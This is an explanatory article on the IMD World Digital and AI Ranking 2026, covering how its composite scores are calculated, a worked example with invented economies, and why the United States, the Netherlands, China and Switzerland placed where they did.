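# The IMD World Digital and AI Ranking 2026

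## What the ranking measures and how the scores are calculated

The World Digital and AI Ranking (WDAIR) ranks economies each year by how well they develop, adopt and govern digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI). IMD, a business school in Lausanne, Switzerland, published the 2026 edition on 11 November 2026. The ranking replaces the World Digital Competitiveness Ranking (WDCR), which ran from 2017 to 2025. It covers 70 economies, a term used instead of "countries" because Hong Kong and Taiwan are ranked separately. The United States came first, Singapore second and the Netherlands third.

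Like most international league tables, the WDAIR is a composite index. IMD gives each indicator a weight and combines them all into one score per economy. IMD's *The detailed methodology behind the ranking* (2026) counts 88 indicators. Some are statistics, such as internet bandwidth speed. Others record business executives' opinions, for example on the agility of the companies around them.

IMD's World Competitiveness Center, led by Professor Arturo Bris, compiles the ranking. The Center has compared economies for more than 37 years. Its oldest product is the World Competitiveness Ranking, which covers an economy's whole business environment, from prices and public finance to schools and roads. According to the World Competitiveness Booklet of IMD (2026), the Center works with 73 partner institutes, which supply national data and help distribute its survey of executives. IMD uses the same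 method for both rankings, "with certain nuances", so the details it has published for the older ranking help explain the digital one.

IMD aims to judge how well an economy can create, use and regulate digital technology and AI so that both the economy and society gain lasting benefits, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong ranks 4th in Asia in digital, AI competitiveness* (2026). IMD explicitly assumes that digital transformation happens mainly inside enterprises, private or state-owned, and to a lesser extent in government and society. Success then depends on combining several capabilities, putting technology to productive use and building enough trust for people to keep using it. The overall rank does not show which economy builds the most capable AI models, and an economy that builds none can still place high if its companies, schools and regulators do well on the other indicators.

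### The top ten

Inside IT's *Schweiz fällt zurück bei Digitalisierung* (2026) lists the top ten economies in order. The right-hand column adds each economy's place in the World Competitiveness Ranking of June 2026, which also covers 70 economies.

| WDAIR 2026 | Economy | World Competitiveness Ranking 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 10 |
| 2 | Singapore | 1 |
| 3 | Netherlands | 8 |
| 4 | Denmark | 6 |
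| 5 | Canada | 16 |
| 6 | Sweden | 9 |
| 7 | China | 12 |
| 8 | Finland | 19 |
| 9 | Switzerland | 3 |
| 10 | South Korea | 21 |

Six of the digital top ten are also in the general top ten, which is unsurprising because the two rankings share a minority of their indicators. Even so, South Korea, Canada and Finland each rank eleven places higher on the digital list than on the general one. Hong Kong is second on the general list and 11th on the digital one, and Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and Ireland are also in the general top ten but not the digital top ten. The WDAIR clearly measures something other than a good business climate, though a good business climate seems to help.

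### From three factors to five

The Center started the WDCR in 2017, a year that IMD (2025) associates with excitement over blockchain and the arrival of voice assistants such as Alexa in people's homes. AI was at most one technology among several. The ranking had three factors: knowledge, technology and future readiness, which is how well prepared an economy is for digital change. In 2018 it used 50 indicators and covered 63 economies. The United States fell to second place in 2022 and ranked first in 2023 (IMD, *Incorporating AI technology from the top down will build digital nationhood*, 2023). Switzerland ranked first in the 2025 edition, the last under the old name.

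The Center rebuilt the ranking around AI for 2026. The ranking now has five factors instead of three, 15 sub-factors, and new AI indicators that bring the total to 88, and it covers 70 economies instead of 69, according to *TMA เปิดผล "WDAIR 2026" เผยไทยอยู่อันดับ 43 จาก 70 เขตเศรษฐกิจ* (2026), a release from the Thailand Management Association, IMD's Thai partner, carried by RYT9. The additional economy is presumably Vietnam, which IMD added to its general ranking this year. Because of these changes, ranks published in 2025 are not directly comparable with those of 2026.

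IMD averages the factors with equal weights, so the change from three factors to five reduced each factor's weight from a third of the overall score to a fifth. Technology, which used to be a factor on its own, now shares one with infrastructure, and governance has the same weight as the two combined.

Each factor contains three sub-factors:

| Factor | Sub-factors | Some of the indicators |
|---|---|---|
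| Governance | Regulatory framework; digital and AI governance; public leadership | Protection of intellectual property; AI laws passed |
| Technology and infrastructure | Technological framework; capital and AI investment; research infrastructure | Investment in telecommunications; stock-market value of IT and media companies |
| Efficiency | Practices; business agility; AI adoption | Network Readiness Index; use of AI in cities |
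| Workforce development | Talent; education and training; AI readiness | Employee training; highly skilled foreign staff |
| Values | Trust; societal attitudes; probably ethics | Public trust in AI; companies' steps against bias in algorithms |

The sub-factors of the first four factors come from the Thai release. Those of the fifth, which IMD calls Values, have to be inferred from other reports. ICTjournal's *Compétitivité numérique et IA* (2026) gives Switzerland's place in a sub-factor on trust, and Xinhua lists "Societal attitudes" among the sub-factors in which Hong Kong did well. Both must belong to Values, because the three sub-factors of each of the other factors are already known. The third is probably ethics, since ICTjournal and Netzwoche's *Schweiz verliert im KI-Ranking an Boden* (2026) both describe Values as including trust and ethics, though that sub-factor's official title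 may be longer.

The examples in the last column are from RYT9 and ICTjournal. ICTjournal does not always state which factor an indicator belongs to, so a few of the placings are best guesses. One of the examples, the Network Readiness Index, is itself a composite index of digital readiness, with its own indicators and weights. By using it, IMD adopts another body's judgements about what matters and quite possibly counts some statistics twice.

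IMD lists population, GDP and the exchange rate as background information only, so being large or rich does not directly raise an economy's score. It is unclear whether the 88 indicators include these three. The advertised total of 341 indicators in the World Competitiveness Ranking includes 79 that do not count towards the result. If IMD counts the same way here, the digital ranking is based on 85 indicators.

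### Hard data and survey data

IMD calls the statistical indicators hard data and the executives' answers survey data. The hard data come from international, national and regional organisations, private institutions and the partner institutes. In 2026, as in earlier editions, hard data make up two thirds of the overall weight and survey data one third.

IMD's account of the 2026 method gives the survey questions' combined weight, one-third, but not how many of the 88 indicators they make up. The most recent available split is from 2018. IMD's *Methodology and Principles of Analysis* from that year, which covers all of the Center's rankings, lists 30 hard and 20 survey indicators for the WDCR. Survey questions were then 40% of the indicators but had a third of the weight, so the one-third weight in 2026 does not mean that about 29 of the 88 indicators are survey questions.

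The respondents are middle and senior managers. To get a cross-section of the business community, IMD samples each sector of the economy in proportion to its share of GDP. Respondents may be nationals or expatriates and may work for domestic or foreign companies, but they must have lived in the economy for at least a year. They rate only that economy, on a scale from 1 (the most negative view) to 6 (the most positive).

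IMD's *A reputable ranking needs a solid methodology* (2026) gives the latest survey figures, which are for the World Competitiveness Ranking. Between February and April 2026, 6,900 respondents in 70 economies filled in an online questionnaire, an average of about 99 per economy. The average was almost the same in 2023, at 100 (6,400 replies from 64 economies, according to IMD's *Standard Deviation Method*). If the digital ranking uses the same 2026 round, as the shared method suggests, the answers were more than six months old when it came out.

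A hundred replies give only a rough average. If individual answers to a question have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which is plausible for a six-point scale, the mean of a hundred answers has a standard error of 0.12, and the difference between two economies' means has a standard error of 0.17. The two means would have to be about a third of a point apart before one could say with 95% confidence that the economies' managers disagree. This calculation covers only sampling error, not whether a manager in Seoul and one in Riyadh mean the same thing by a 4.

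IMD has a fair argument for surveying managers. Statistics lag, sometimes by a year or two, and nobody keeps them on some things that matter, such as management practices, attitudes to change and how quickly firms react. ICTjournal reports that besides giving ratings, managers named obstacles to deploying AI on a large scale, and some added comments. The most common obstacle was a shortage of technical specialists, named by 50.4% of respondents worldwide.

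The way the questionnaire reaches respondents may be a weakness. Many of the partner institutes that help distribute it are employers' federations, chambers of commerce or universities, but some are arms of government, among them Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, Saudi Arabia's National Competitiveness Center and the United Arab Emirates' Federal Competitiveness and Statistics Centre. These government bodies have an interest in how their own economies rank. IMD draws up the list of recipients itself, with the institutes' help, and receives the replies in confidence. This limits the problem but does not fully remove it, because respondents may still know who passed the survey on to them.

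### From raw figures to a rank

IMD has published the weights for the 2026 digital ranking but little about how the scores are calculated. The 2018 document explains the calculation, and the 2023 page repeats it almost word for word. The page on the 2026 World Competitiveness Ranking describes the same central step for 70 economies. The core of the method described below is therefore current, but the details on skewed data, missing data and the final scale come from the older texts.

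The central step solves a problem of units. Nobody can add megabits per second to a percentage of GDP or to a manager's 4 out of 6. IMD therefore restates every value as a distance from the average of all economies, measured in standard deviations:

z = (x − x̄) / S

Here x is the economy's own value, x̄ is the mean over all economies, and S is the standard deviation, which describes how widely the economies are spread around that mean:

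S = √( Σ(x − x̄)² / N )

with N for the number of economies. An economy exactly at the mean gets a z of 0, and an economy one standard deviation above it gets +1. IMD calls z the "STD value"; "standardised value" is the more common term. For a few indicators a low figure is the good one (software piracy is IMD's example), and there IMD reverses the order, which in an average amounts to changing the sign of z.

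Before standardising, IMD checks how each set of hard data is distributed. If the distribution is far from the normal bell curve, it replaces the values with their logarithms, because an extreme value can otherwise count too much. Suppose one economy's technology companies are worth a vast sum and those of the other 69 are all worth the same small one. The first economy would get a z of 8.3 and the rest −0.12, and this single indicator would add more to its score than very good results on several others combined. Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal steps, so that 10, 100 and 1,000 become 1, 2 and 3. When the other economies' values also vary, as they do in real data, this reduces the leader's advantage.

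IMD averages each economy's survey answers, then converts the average, X, from the 1–6 scale to a 0–10 scale with the formula 2(X − 1), so an average of 4.5 becomes 7. This makes the published tables easier to read and does not affect the ranking, because a linear conversion leaves every z unchanged.

When an economy has no figure for an indicator, or only one too old to use, IMD fills in the average of that economy's other standardised values in the same sub-factor. This assumes that the economy performs as well on the missing indicator as it does on the others, which is reasonable for related statistics. The assumption is less reliable for AI indicators, because an economy with excellent general regulation may have done little on AI in particular.

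#### Weights

Next IMD averages the standardised values within each sub-factor. Every hard indicator has a weight of 1. Survey indicators have a different weight, set so that together they come to a third of the total. If there are H hard indicators and Q survey indicators, and each survey indicator has the weight w, the condition is

wQ / (H + wQ) = 1/3, which gives w = H / 2Q.

In 2018, with 30 hard and 20 survey indicators, w was 0.75, so one survey question counted three quarters as much as one statistic. In the 2026 World Competitiveness Ranking, which has 170 hard and 92 survey indicators by the booklet's count, w is 0.92.

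Survey opinion makes up one third of the ranking as a whole, but its share can differ within each sub-factor. Using the survey weight of 0.75 again, a sub-factor with one hard indicator and four survey indicators would be three quarters opinion, while one with five hard indicators and a single survey question would be 13% opinion. IMD has not published the mix for each sub-factor on its method page, so one can only guess where opinion dominates. It is more likely to do so in trust than in research infrastructure.

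All 15 sub-factors then have the same weight, about 6.67% each, however many indicators they contain. IMD compares this to building fire barriers, because a wrong statistic can damage its own sub-factor but cannot spread to others. The drawback is that indicators have unequal weights only because their sub-factors differ in size. Each indicator contributes 1.67% of the overall result in a sub-factor with four equally weighted indicators, but only 0.83% in one with eight. The average across all 88 indicators is a little over 1%.

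IMD ranks economies on each indicator, sub-factor and factor, as well as overall. A news headline about an economy ranking 48th on one indicator may be accurate but concern only about one hundredth of that economy's overall score.

#### Scores

In the last steps, IMD averages three sub-factors to get each factor result and converts the results to scores on a common scale from 0 to 100. It then averages each economy's five factor scores, adjusts the averages so that the leading economy has exactly 100, and ranks the economies by adjusted score.

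On the common scale, only one economy in one factor gets 100, and only one gets 0. In IMD's 2026 World Competitiveness Ranking, Singapore has the 100, for business efficiency, and Venezuela has the 0, for government efficiency. Scores for economic performance run from 14.77 to 85.18, the score of the United Arab Emirates. That is a range of 70 points, compared with 98 for government efficiency. The two factors have equal weights, but an economy can gain or lose more ground in the one with the wider range. The same must be true of the five factors of the WDAIR, whatever their ranges turn out to be.

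IMD does not explain how it raises the leader's score to 100, but the method can be worked out from its published figures. Singapore's four factor scores in the World Competitiveness Ranking average 89.375 and its overall score is 100, so IMD has either added 10.625 or multiplied by 1.119. Hong Kong's factor scores average 84.925, which would become 95.55 by addition or 95.02 by multiplication, and its published score is 95.55. Adding 10.625 also reproduces the scores of Switzerland, Denmark and last-placed Venezuela, so the adjustment is a simple addition. A score of 100 therefore means only that an economy ranked first that year, and a score of 93 does not mean that an economy is 93% as good as the leader. The difference between two economies' scores equals the difference between their average factor scores.

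Using a simple average fits poorly with IMD's own theory that digital success depends on the ability to combine capabilities, not on strength in any single one. An economy with standardised values of +2 in one sub-factor and −2 in another gets the same result as an economy with 0 in both. If IMD wanted the ranking to reflect its theory, it could use a geometric mean, which marks down uneven profiles, or set a minimum for each factor. There are good practical reasons to keep the simple average, chiefly that anyone can follow it. But a high overall rank is not evidence that an economy is balanced, so readers also need the factor ranks.

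### A worked example

This example shows the whole calculation with three invented economies, A, B and C, and three indicators, two of them hard data and one a survey question. With H = 2 and Q = 1, the survey weight w is 1, so a plain average of the three indicators gives the survey its one-third share.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection speed (megabits per second) | 300 | 290 | 100 |
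| – standardised | 0.76 | 0.65 | −1.41 |
| Research spending (% of GDP) | 3.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| – standardised | 0.64 | 0.77 | −1.41 |
| Managers' rating of company agility (1–6) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| – standardised | 0.81 | 0.60 | −1.41 |
| Average of standardised values | 0.74 | 0.68 | −1.41 |
| Score (0–100) | 100 | 97.2 | 0 |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 |

For connection speed, the mean is 230 and the standard deviation is 92.0, so A's value is (300 − 230) / 92.0 = 0.76. The other entries are calculated the same way. To produce the scores, the best average is set to 100 and the worst to 0. B's average is (0.675 + 1.412) / (0.736 + 1.412), or 97.2%, of the way from the worst to the best, so B scores 97.2. The real ranking has more levels of averaging between these rows, but each uses the same operation.

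The ranks 1, 2 and 3 are evenly spaced, but the scores are not. A leads B by 0.06 standard deviations, and B leads C by 2.09, more than thirty times as much.

A small change in the survey answers can reverse the first two. Suppose that a hundred managers answered in each economy, and that ten of those in B had ticked a 5 instead of a 4, with all other answers unchanged. B's mean rating rises from 4.5 to 4.6, which lifts its average to 0.71 and puts it ahead of A, now at 0.70. A difference of 0.1 in a survey mean is well inside the sampling error worked out above, so on these numbers the order of A and B is close to a coin toss. A's average fell from 0.74 to 0.70 although nothing in A changed, because standardised values depend on how the other economies perform.

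If C instead triples its connection speed to 300, level with A, and the survey answers return to their original values, C's average rises from −1.41 to −0.70, but C is still third. More surprisingly, B's standardised value for speed falls from 0.65 to −1.41, even though its connections are as fast as before, because at 290 it is now the slowest of three economies with nearly identical speeds. C had that same value when it was almost 200 megabits behind. Standardising gives every indicator the same spread, including those on which the economies differ too little for users to notice. The effect is milder with 70 economies than with three, but it still exists, and it matters most for things that nearly all rich economies already have.

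The gaps between real scores are uneven in the same way. In the 2026 World Competitiveness Ranking, the United Arab Emirates, Denmark and Ireland are fifth, sixth and seventh with 94.09, 94.08 and 94.06. The Netherlands is eighth with 90.13, which is 3.93 points below Ireland. Japan and Kuwait, 30th and 31st, have the same score to two decimal places.

Inside IT reports a WDAIR score of 93.55 for Switzerland, which ranks ninth. The United States, in first place, has 100 by construction, so the gap between first and ninth is 6.45 points, an average of about 0.8 per place. Germany, in 18th place, scores below 90.

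## The United States, Singapore and China: technology strength and governance rank

The United States ranks first in the WDAIR, Singapore second, the Netherlands third and China seventh. Singapore is the only one of the 70 economies in the top five on all five factors, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's report *IMD назвала США, Сингапур и Нидерланды самыми развитыми странами в сфере ИИ* (2026).

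The United States ranks first and Singapore second, although Singapore does well on every factor. IMD averages scores rather than ranks, so the size of each lead matters. The United States trails Singapore on at least one factor, so its combined lead on the others must outweigh that deficit.

### IMD's account of the different routes

IMD attributes the American lead to high investment, a powerful technology sector, a strong ability to do research and bring the results to market, and relatively light regulation. The Spanish news agency EFE reported these reasons in *EU y China, las dos economías mejor preparadas para la IA* (Montañez Romero, 2026).

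The first three match things that IMD measures, such as AI investment, research infrastructure and the stock-market value of technology companies. The effect of light regulation is less clear. AI laws passed are one of the governance indicators, so an economy with few such laws presumably loses points there. Light rules could still help the American score. Managers who like them may give the regulatory questions high marks, which would raise the governance score. The rules may also encourage companies to invest more and adopt AI faster, which would raise other factors, but the ranking does not test whether they do.

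"Light" regulation also describes the federal government better than the states. Federal policy moved towards deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI-related bills, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). How well the United States does on the count of AI laws may depend on whether IMD includes state laws.

RYT9 summarises IMD's account of the other economies. In China, the state leads the deployment and scaling of AI. European countries prepare through consumer protection, governance and safety. Singapore stands out for its balanced combination of all the factors.

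The Netherlands, the highest-placed European economy, fits the European description only in part. Its government scores relatively high on regulating AI and setting a framework for it, but much lower on using AI itself and on working with business to develop and introduce it, according to MKB-Nederland's *Nederland scoort derde plaats op AI-readiness* (2026). MKB-Nederland, an employers' association for small and medium-sized businesses, adds that the country has slipped a few places on AI adoption within a year and that its access to talent is under pressure. The association wants less burdensome regulation and more public support for companies, so it has a reason to emphasize weaknesses. The Netherlands still ranks third overall, despite its government's lower scores on using AI.

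Arturo Bris, director of the World Competitiveness Center, says the countries best prepared to benefit from AI are not necessarily those with the most impressive national AI publicity or the most stand-alone AI projects. The Center's explanation is that in many organisations the technology was ready before the things needed to support it. This seems sensible and is consistent with Singapore's result. But publicity is not among the known indicators, so the remark is best read as Bris's interpretation.

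### Do the strongest technology economies have weaker governance?

According to RYT9, IMD says that the technologically strongest countries often rank lower on governance, and warns that weak governance could lead to costs later.

IMD gives this warning because it expects the winners to be economies where AI is cheap and safe to try, easy to integrate, and trusted by society. Good governance helps with safety and trust. An economy that neglects governance may deploy AI quickly at first, but will struggle later if customers and citizens refuse to accept the results. The commercial opportunity then goes to countries and companies that use AI in ways the public accepts.

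IMD's *Strong institutions are economies’ greatest buffer against economic shocks* (2026), on the World Competitiveness Ranking, likewise treats credible institutions, predictable rules and public trust as central to competitiveness in general. Luxembourg's Chamber of Commerce observes that in the United States, Canada, France and Germany the use of AI is growing faster than public trust in it. It warns that AI may have difficulty spreading in the long run without public support (reported in Le Quotidien's *Intelligence artificielle*, 2026).

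The Chamber's four examples fit IMD's argument poorly, though. France and Germany are subject to the European Union's AI Act, one of the most extensive AI laws in the world, while the United States has no comparable federal law. If trust lags behind use in all four, weak regulation can hardly be the whole explanation. People may distrust AI because it is new, because they fear for their jobs or because they have seen it make mistakes. One year's ranking also cannot confirm the prediction of later problems. A proper test would compare economies that had similar technology but different governance in 2026, and see which of them use AI more several years later.

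#### Checking the claim against factor ranks

The claim about ranks is easier to check, at least roughly. Reported results allow a comparison for four economies.

| Economy | Technology and infrastructure | Governance | Does it fit the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Top five | Top five | No |
| South Korea | 3 | 27 | Yes |
| Thailand | 23 | 55 | Similar gap, but not among the strongest in technology |
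| Luxembourg | Very probably below 14th | 14 | Opposite pattern, and not among the strongest in technology |

Luxembourg's entry for technology is inferred from two of the three sub-factors. Le Quotidien reports that the country ranks 40th for capital and AI investment and 46th for research infrastructure, so it would need an extraordinarily high rank on the third to place 14th for technology overall.

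Only Singapore and South Korea are in the technology top five, and only one of them fits the pattern. The United States would presumably be a third case. IMD's mention of light regulation suggests that the United States ranks lower on governance than on technology, but the factor on which it misses the top five could also be Values, which includes public trust in AI.

Singapore is an exception, but it doesn't contradict a claim about what "often" happens. It shows that an economy can excel at both technology and governance, though this may be easier for a city-state with one level of government. The correlation between the two factors across all 70 economies would be much better evidence than a handful of examples.

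#### Why the pattern could appear anyway

Even if most of the top technology economies did rank lower on governance, this might not mean much. When two rankings are related but not identical, the economies at the top of one will, on average, rank lower on the other, because they have little or no room to rank higher.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that technology and governance scores both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.7, so that economies with strong technology usually have strong governance. The top five in technology, whose average technology rank is 3, would have an average governance rank of about 11. IMD could then truthfully say that the strongest technology economies tend to rank lower on governance, even though strong technology and strong governance go together in this example. The reverse would also be true, because the top five in governance would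 average about 11th in technology.

Under the same assumptions, the economy ranked third for technology would rank about 12th for governance on average, and 27th or lower about one time in ten. So South Korea's gap is larger than this effect would normally produce, and may well have a separate cause. But a few gaps of that size are to be expected among 70 economies.

#### What the pattern could say about regulation

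Even if technology strength and governance rank are in tension, the ranks do not show that regulation slows technology down or that weak regulation speeds it up, partly because the governance factor does not measure how strict an economy's rules are. It covers the protection of intellectual property, AI laws and public leadership, which probably includes the government's own use of AI. A low rank can mean that rules are missing, that managers dislike the existing rules or that ministries are slow to adopt new tools. The Dutch results show that these can differ widely within one country.

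The direction of cause is also unclear, because several explanations would produce the same ranks. Strict rules might hold companies back. Equally, a large technology industry might lobby against new rules, or governments might delay legislation for fear of driving the industry away. A third factor might also affect both. A very large home market, for example, attracts investment and may also come with a political system that takes longer to pass laws.

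Following economies over time would help, especially if some changed their rules while similar ones did not. IMD has recalculated the 2025 results under the new method, so there are two comparable years, but that is too short a time for most laws to show an effect.

Another index also shows how much the assessment of American governance depends on the definition used. The Network Readiness Index, which IMD uses as one of its indicators, gives the United States 86.48 for governance and 82.47 for technology, and ranks it first overall for the fourth year running. This does not refute IMD, because the index's governance and technology scores are not directly comparable. Finland, in second place, also scores much higher on governance than on technology (66.28), so high governance scores may be common among rich countries. Still, a report that describes American digital governance as weak should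 say whose definition it is using.

### Why the Netherlands ranks above China

Chinese laboratories build the best open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run because their developers publish the trained parameters. These models are some months behind the best American ones. The Netherlands has no laboratory at that level, yet it ranks four places above China. Many people would expect China to rank higher. Montañez Romero's headline calls the United States and China the two best-prepared economies, but the story's first sentence correctly puts China seventh.

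The main reason is that the WDAIR measures conditions across a whole economy, so a few excellent laboratories affect only a small part of the result. Suppose all indicators have about the same weight, and China has a very large lead over the Netherlands, three standard deviations, on an indicator closely tied to advanced models. The Netherlands cancels that lead if it is half a standard deviation ahead on six other indicators, such as employee training or the protection of intellectual property.

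China's size does not help it much. Where IMD divides a statistic by GDP or population, a huge total can become an ordinary figure. China's averages also combine poor rural provinces with Shenzhen and Beijing, whereas the Netherlands is small, rich and densely connected.

There is a good argument for measuring AI readiness this way. A Dutch company can download a Chinese open-weight model on the day it comes out, but it cannot get trained staff, well-organised data or customers' trust as quickly. For an economy that wants to use AI, these may matter more than having a leading laboratory nearby. Five of the top ten economies are European, although Europe has relatively few large companies that develop AI.

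Measuring only advanced models would also be a poor way to rank 70 economies. Stanford HAI finds that advanced model development and large-scale computing power remain concentrated in a few countries. Most economies would therefore score close to zero, leaving little basis for ranking them.

Readers who want to know which countries are at the frontier of AI need other measures, such as the strength of each country's best models and the amount of computing power it has. The six-place gap between the United States and China in the WDAIR does not show how far apart they are on these measures. The Netherlands ranks between them but would be far behind both on either measure. Its best-known contribution to advanced AI is the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing the most advanced chips.

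Since 2024, IMD has also ranked companies by their AI development. This list seems to reflect the frontier of AI more closely than the country ranking does. According to ПРАЙМ, 11 of the top 20 companies are American and three are Chinese. Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft are the top three, while Tencent is seventh and Alibaba eighth. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers of AI models, are not in the top ten. IMD may be ranking only publicly traded companies, which would exclude OpenAI, and would have excluded Anthropic until its shares began trading on 19 November.

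Asian companies hold 22 of the top 50 places in IMD's company list, more than twice as many as in 2025, and Montañez Romero reports that IMD attributes this partly to their strength in AI patents. China has 18% of these patents and Japan and South Korea together have 29%, according to Gestión's *Estados Unidos lidera el ranking de economías mejor preparadas para la IA* (2026). The percentages presumably cover only patents held by the listed companies, since China usually has a far larger share in counts of all AI patents worldwide. The number of patents a company owns also does not show whether it has a leading model, since a laboratory can build one while owning very few.

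## Switzerland: why two different falls were reported

Switzerland ranks ninth in the WDAIR. The Swiss IT publication Inside IT reported that it had fallen from first, while Netzwoche, another Swiss IT publication, reported on the same day that it had fallen from third. Both figures are defensible because IMD now has two sets of ranks for 2025.

One set of 2025 ranks is from the WDCR that IMD published in November 2025, with Switzerland in first place. The other set is from IMD's recalculation of past rankings, back to 2022, using its new five-factor method, as 박 reports in *한국 디지털·AI 경쟁력 세계 10위…효율성 10계단 뛰었다* (2026), an article for ZDNet Korea. A recalculated 2025 rank is the place an economy would have had if the WDAIR had already existed. Inside IT compared the 2026 result with the published rank, while Netzwoche almost certainly used the recalculated one.

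It is fairly safe to infer that Switzerland's third place comes from the recalculated 2025 ranking. Singapore was third in the published 2025 ranking, so Switzerland's rank can't come from there. Netzwoche also gives Switzerland's 2025 ranks on digital and AI governance and on AI adoption, sub-factors the old ranking didn't have, so those ranks must be recalculated too. According to 박, Canada was first and the United States fourth in the recalculated ranking, which leaves third place free. ICTjournal also reports that Switzerland fell from third, but its article is adapted from Netzwoche's, so it isn't independent evidence.

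In June, IMD (2026) moved Switzerland from first to third in its 2026 World Competitiveness Ranking, which covers general competitiveness. This could add to the confusion, but the third place's resemblance to Netzwoche's figure is a coincidence.

### Published and recalculated ranks

The published 2025 ranks below are from MerxWire's *2025 World Digital Competitiveness Ranking* (2026), which lists that year's top ten. The recalculated ranks are from 박 and Netzwoche. A dash marks a missing figure.

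| Economy | Published 2025 rank | Recalculated 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| United States | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Singapore | 3 | – | 2 |
| Hong Kong | 4 | – | 11 |
| Netherlands | 6 | – | 3 |
| Canada | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Taiwan | 10 | – | 13 |
| South Korea | Below 10 | 18 | 10 |

Canada is the clearest example of why the choice of 2025 rank matters, because it rose two places from its published rank but fell four from its recalculated rank. Switzerland fell from both, and only the size of the fall differs.

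The table also shows roughly which economies overtook Switzerland. Eight are ahead of it in 2026, while only two, Canada and one other, were ahead in the recalculated 2025 ranking. The United States has since passed Switzerland, and so has China, which 박 describes as entering the top ten this year. At least four of Singapore, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Finland also passed it.

### How much of the fall comes from the new method

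The obvious way to divide Switzerland's fall is to attribute the two-place drop from first to third to the new method, and the six-place drop from third to ninth to new data.

According to Inside IT, IMD attributes Switzerland's lower rank mainly to new criteria on the use of AI in government and business. New criteria are a change of method, so one would expect the change of method to account for more than two of the eight places.

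The likely explanation is that some of the new AI indicators have no values for 2025. 박 gives South Korea's rank in both years for many indicators, including AI laws passed, but only a 2026 rank for several new ones, such as an AI adoption index and an index of core government systems. If IMD had no earlier figures for these, it had to recalculate the 2025 ranking without them. Their effect would then appear only in 2026 and would look like a change in the data.

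The effect could be large. Suppose a sub-factor had three equally weighted indicators in the recalculated 2025 ranking, on which Switzerland averaged +1.2 standard deviations, and IMD adds three more in 2026, on which it averages −0.6. Switzerland's sub-factor average drops from 1.2 to 0.3, even if nothing in the country has changed, and its average for the whole factor drops by 0.3. If the best and worst economies are about three standard deviations apart on that factor, Switzerland loses 10 points there and 2 points overall. Places in this year's top nine are about 0.8 points apart on average, so one such sub-factor could lower Switzerland by two or three places.

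Switzerland fell from third to 31st on digital and AI governance in a single year. South Korea fell from 12th to 28th on the same sub-factor, while rising on most others. Governments rarely get that much worse in a year. Other countries may have improved quickly, but new indicators seem a more plausible explanation.

The split also depends on applying the new method first and the new data second, and the reverse order could give a different answer. For example, if Switzerland would have come second in 2026 under the old method, the new data would account for one place of the fall and the new method for seven. This can't be checked, because IMD has replaced the old ranking and there is no 2026 result under the old method. Attributing two places to the method and six to the data is therefore correct as a description of the published figures, but a poor guide to what caused the fall.

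### How an added economy can change the order

The 2026 edition also ranks one more economy than the 2025 edition, which can move others in two ways. First, a newcomer pushes down every economy it outranks. This did not happen to Switzerland, since all eight economies ahead of it were already in the 2025 edition.

Less obviously, a newcomer also changes the mean and standard deviation used to calculate every score. Suppose 69 economies have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on some indicator, and a newcomer joins with a value of −2. The standard deviation rises to 1.02, so the gaps between the older members' scores shrink by about 2%. If the newcomer is exactly average on another indicator, the standard deviation falls slightly and the gaps grow by 0.7%.

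The newcomer can make two other economies swap places even if neither has changed and it ranks far below both. Suppose one economy leads the other by 1.00 on the first indicator and trails it by 0.99 on the second, so it is just ahead overall. After the newcomer is added, the gap on the first indicator is 0.98 and the gap on the second is almost 1.00, which puts the other economy ahead.

Swaps like this happen only when two scores are nearly tied. IMD's scores are sometimes just hundredths of a point apart, so swaps do occur, but they could hardly explain a fall of six places.

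### Which comparisons are sound

The way to judge whether an economy has moved up or down since last year is to compare its 2026 rank with its recalculated 2025 rank. IMD's Thai partner, the Thailand Management Association, also recommends this in its release, which the news site ThaiPublica (2026) published too. The comparison is sound for the overall rank, with the reservation about new indicators, but weaker for sub-factors that are mostly about AI, where a few new indicators can change the result completely.

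The published 2025 rank is comparable with the ranks in earlier editions of the WDCR. Comparing it with the recalculated 2025 rank shows how much the new method favours or hurts an economy. For Canada, the difference was six places. Inside IT compared the published 2025 rank with the 2026 rank, which mixes the effect of the new method with changes in Switzerland itself. Switzerland's published rank did fall from first to ninth, but that is weak evidence of how much the country has changed.

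Single indicators are often easier to compare than overall ranks. If IMD used the same statistic or survey question in both editions, the change of structure does not affect the comparison, and the extra economy can move a rank by one place at most.

Even a sound comparison over one year may not reveal a trend. Under a single method, South Korea's recalculated rank fell from ninth in 2024 to 18th in 2025, and it is now tenth. Switzerland's fall of six places is smaller than either of those changes. The 2027 edition will be more informative, because there will then be two years of data for the AI indicators introduced this year.

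### Strong general rules, slow adoption of AI

Whatever the right starting point, Switzerland's 2026 profile is very uneven. These are the sub-factors with reported ranks:

| Sub-factor | Recalculated 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory framework | – | 1 |
| Talent | – | 3 |
| Technological framework | – | 4 |
| Trust | 1 | 10 |
| AI adoption | 11 | 28 |
| Digital and AI governance | 3 | 31 |
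| Capital and AI investment | – | 31 |

Switzerland's best result and one of its two worst are both in the governance factor. IMD ranks it first in the world for general rules on business and technology, and near the top for intellectual property and laws on scientific research. But it ranks 41st for its regulatory framework on AI and 37th for AI laws passed.

Switzerland's strengths in talent are long-standing. It ranks first for highly skilled foreign staff and for knowledge transfer (the flow of research results into companies), and second for employee training. It also has the top credit rating, according to Inside IT.

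Switzerland does badly at using AI. It ranks 45th for carrying out its national AI strategy and 48th for the use of AI in cities. Inside IT adds that the country is far behind on government computer systems and on the stock-market value of its IT and media companies. Switzerland fell from fifth to 16th on efficiency, the factor that includes AI adoption. IMD sees the same pattern in many European countries, which have strong governance but are slow to put AI into practice.

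Trust is a more surprising weakness, because Switzerland had ranked first on this sub-factor every year since 2022 in the recalculated figures. It now ranks tenth, and only 32nd for the public's trust in AI. Its lowest reported result is 53rd, for companies' steps against bias in algorithms. IMD concludes that advanced technology alone does not calm people's worries about AI, and that governments also need targeted policies and better communication.

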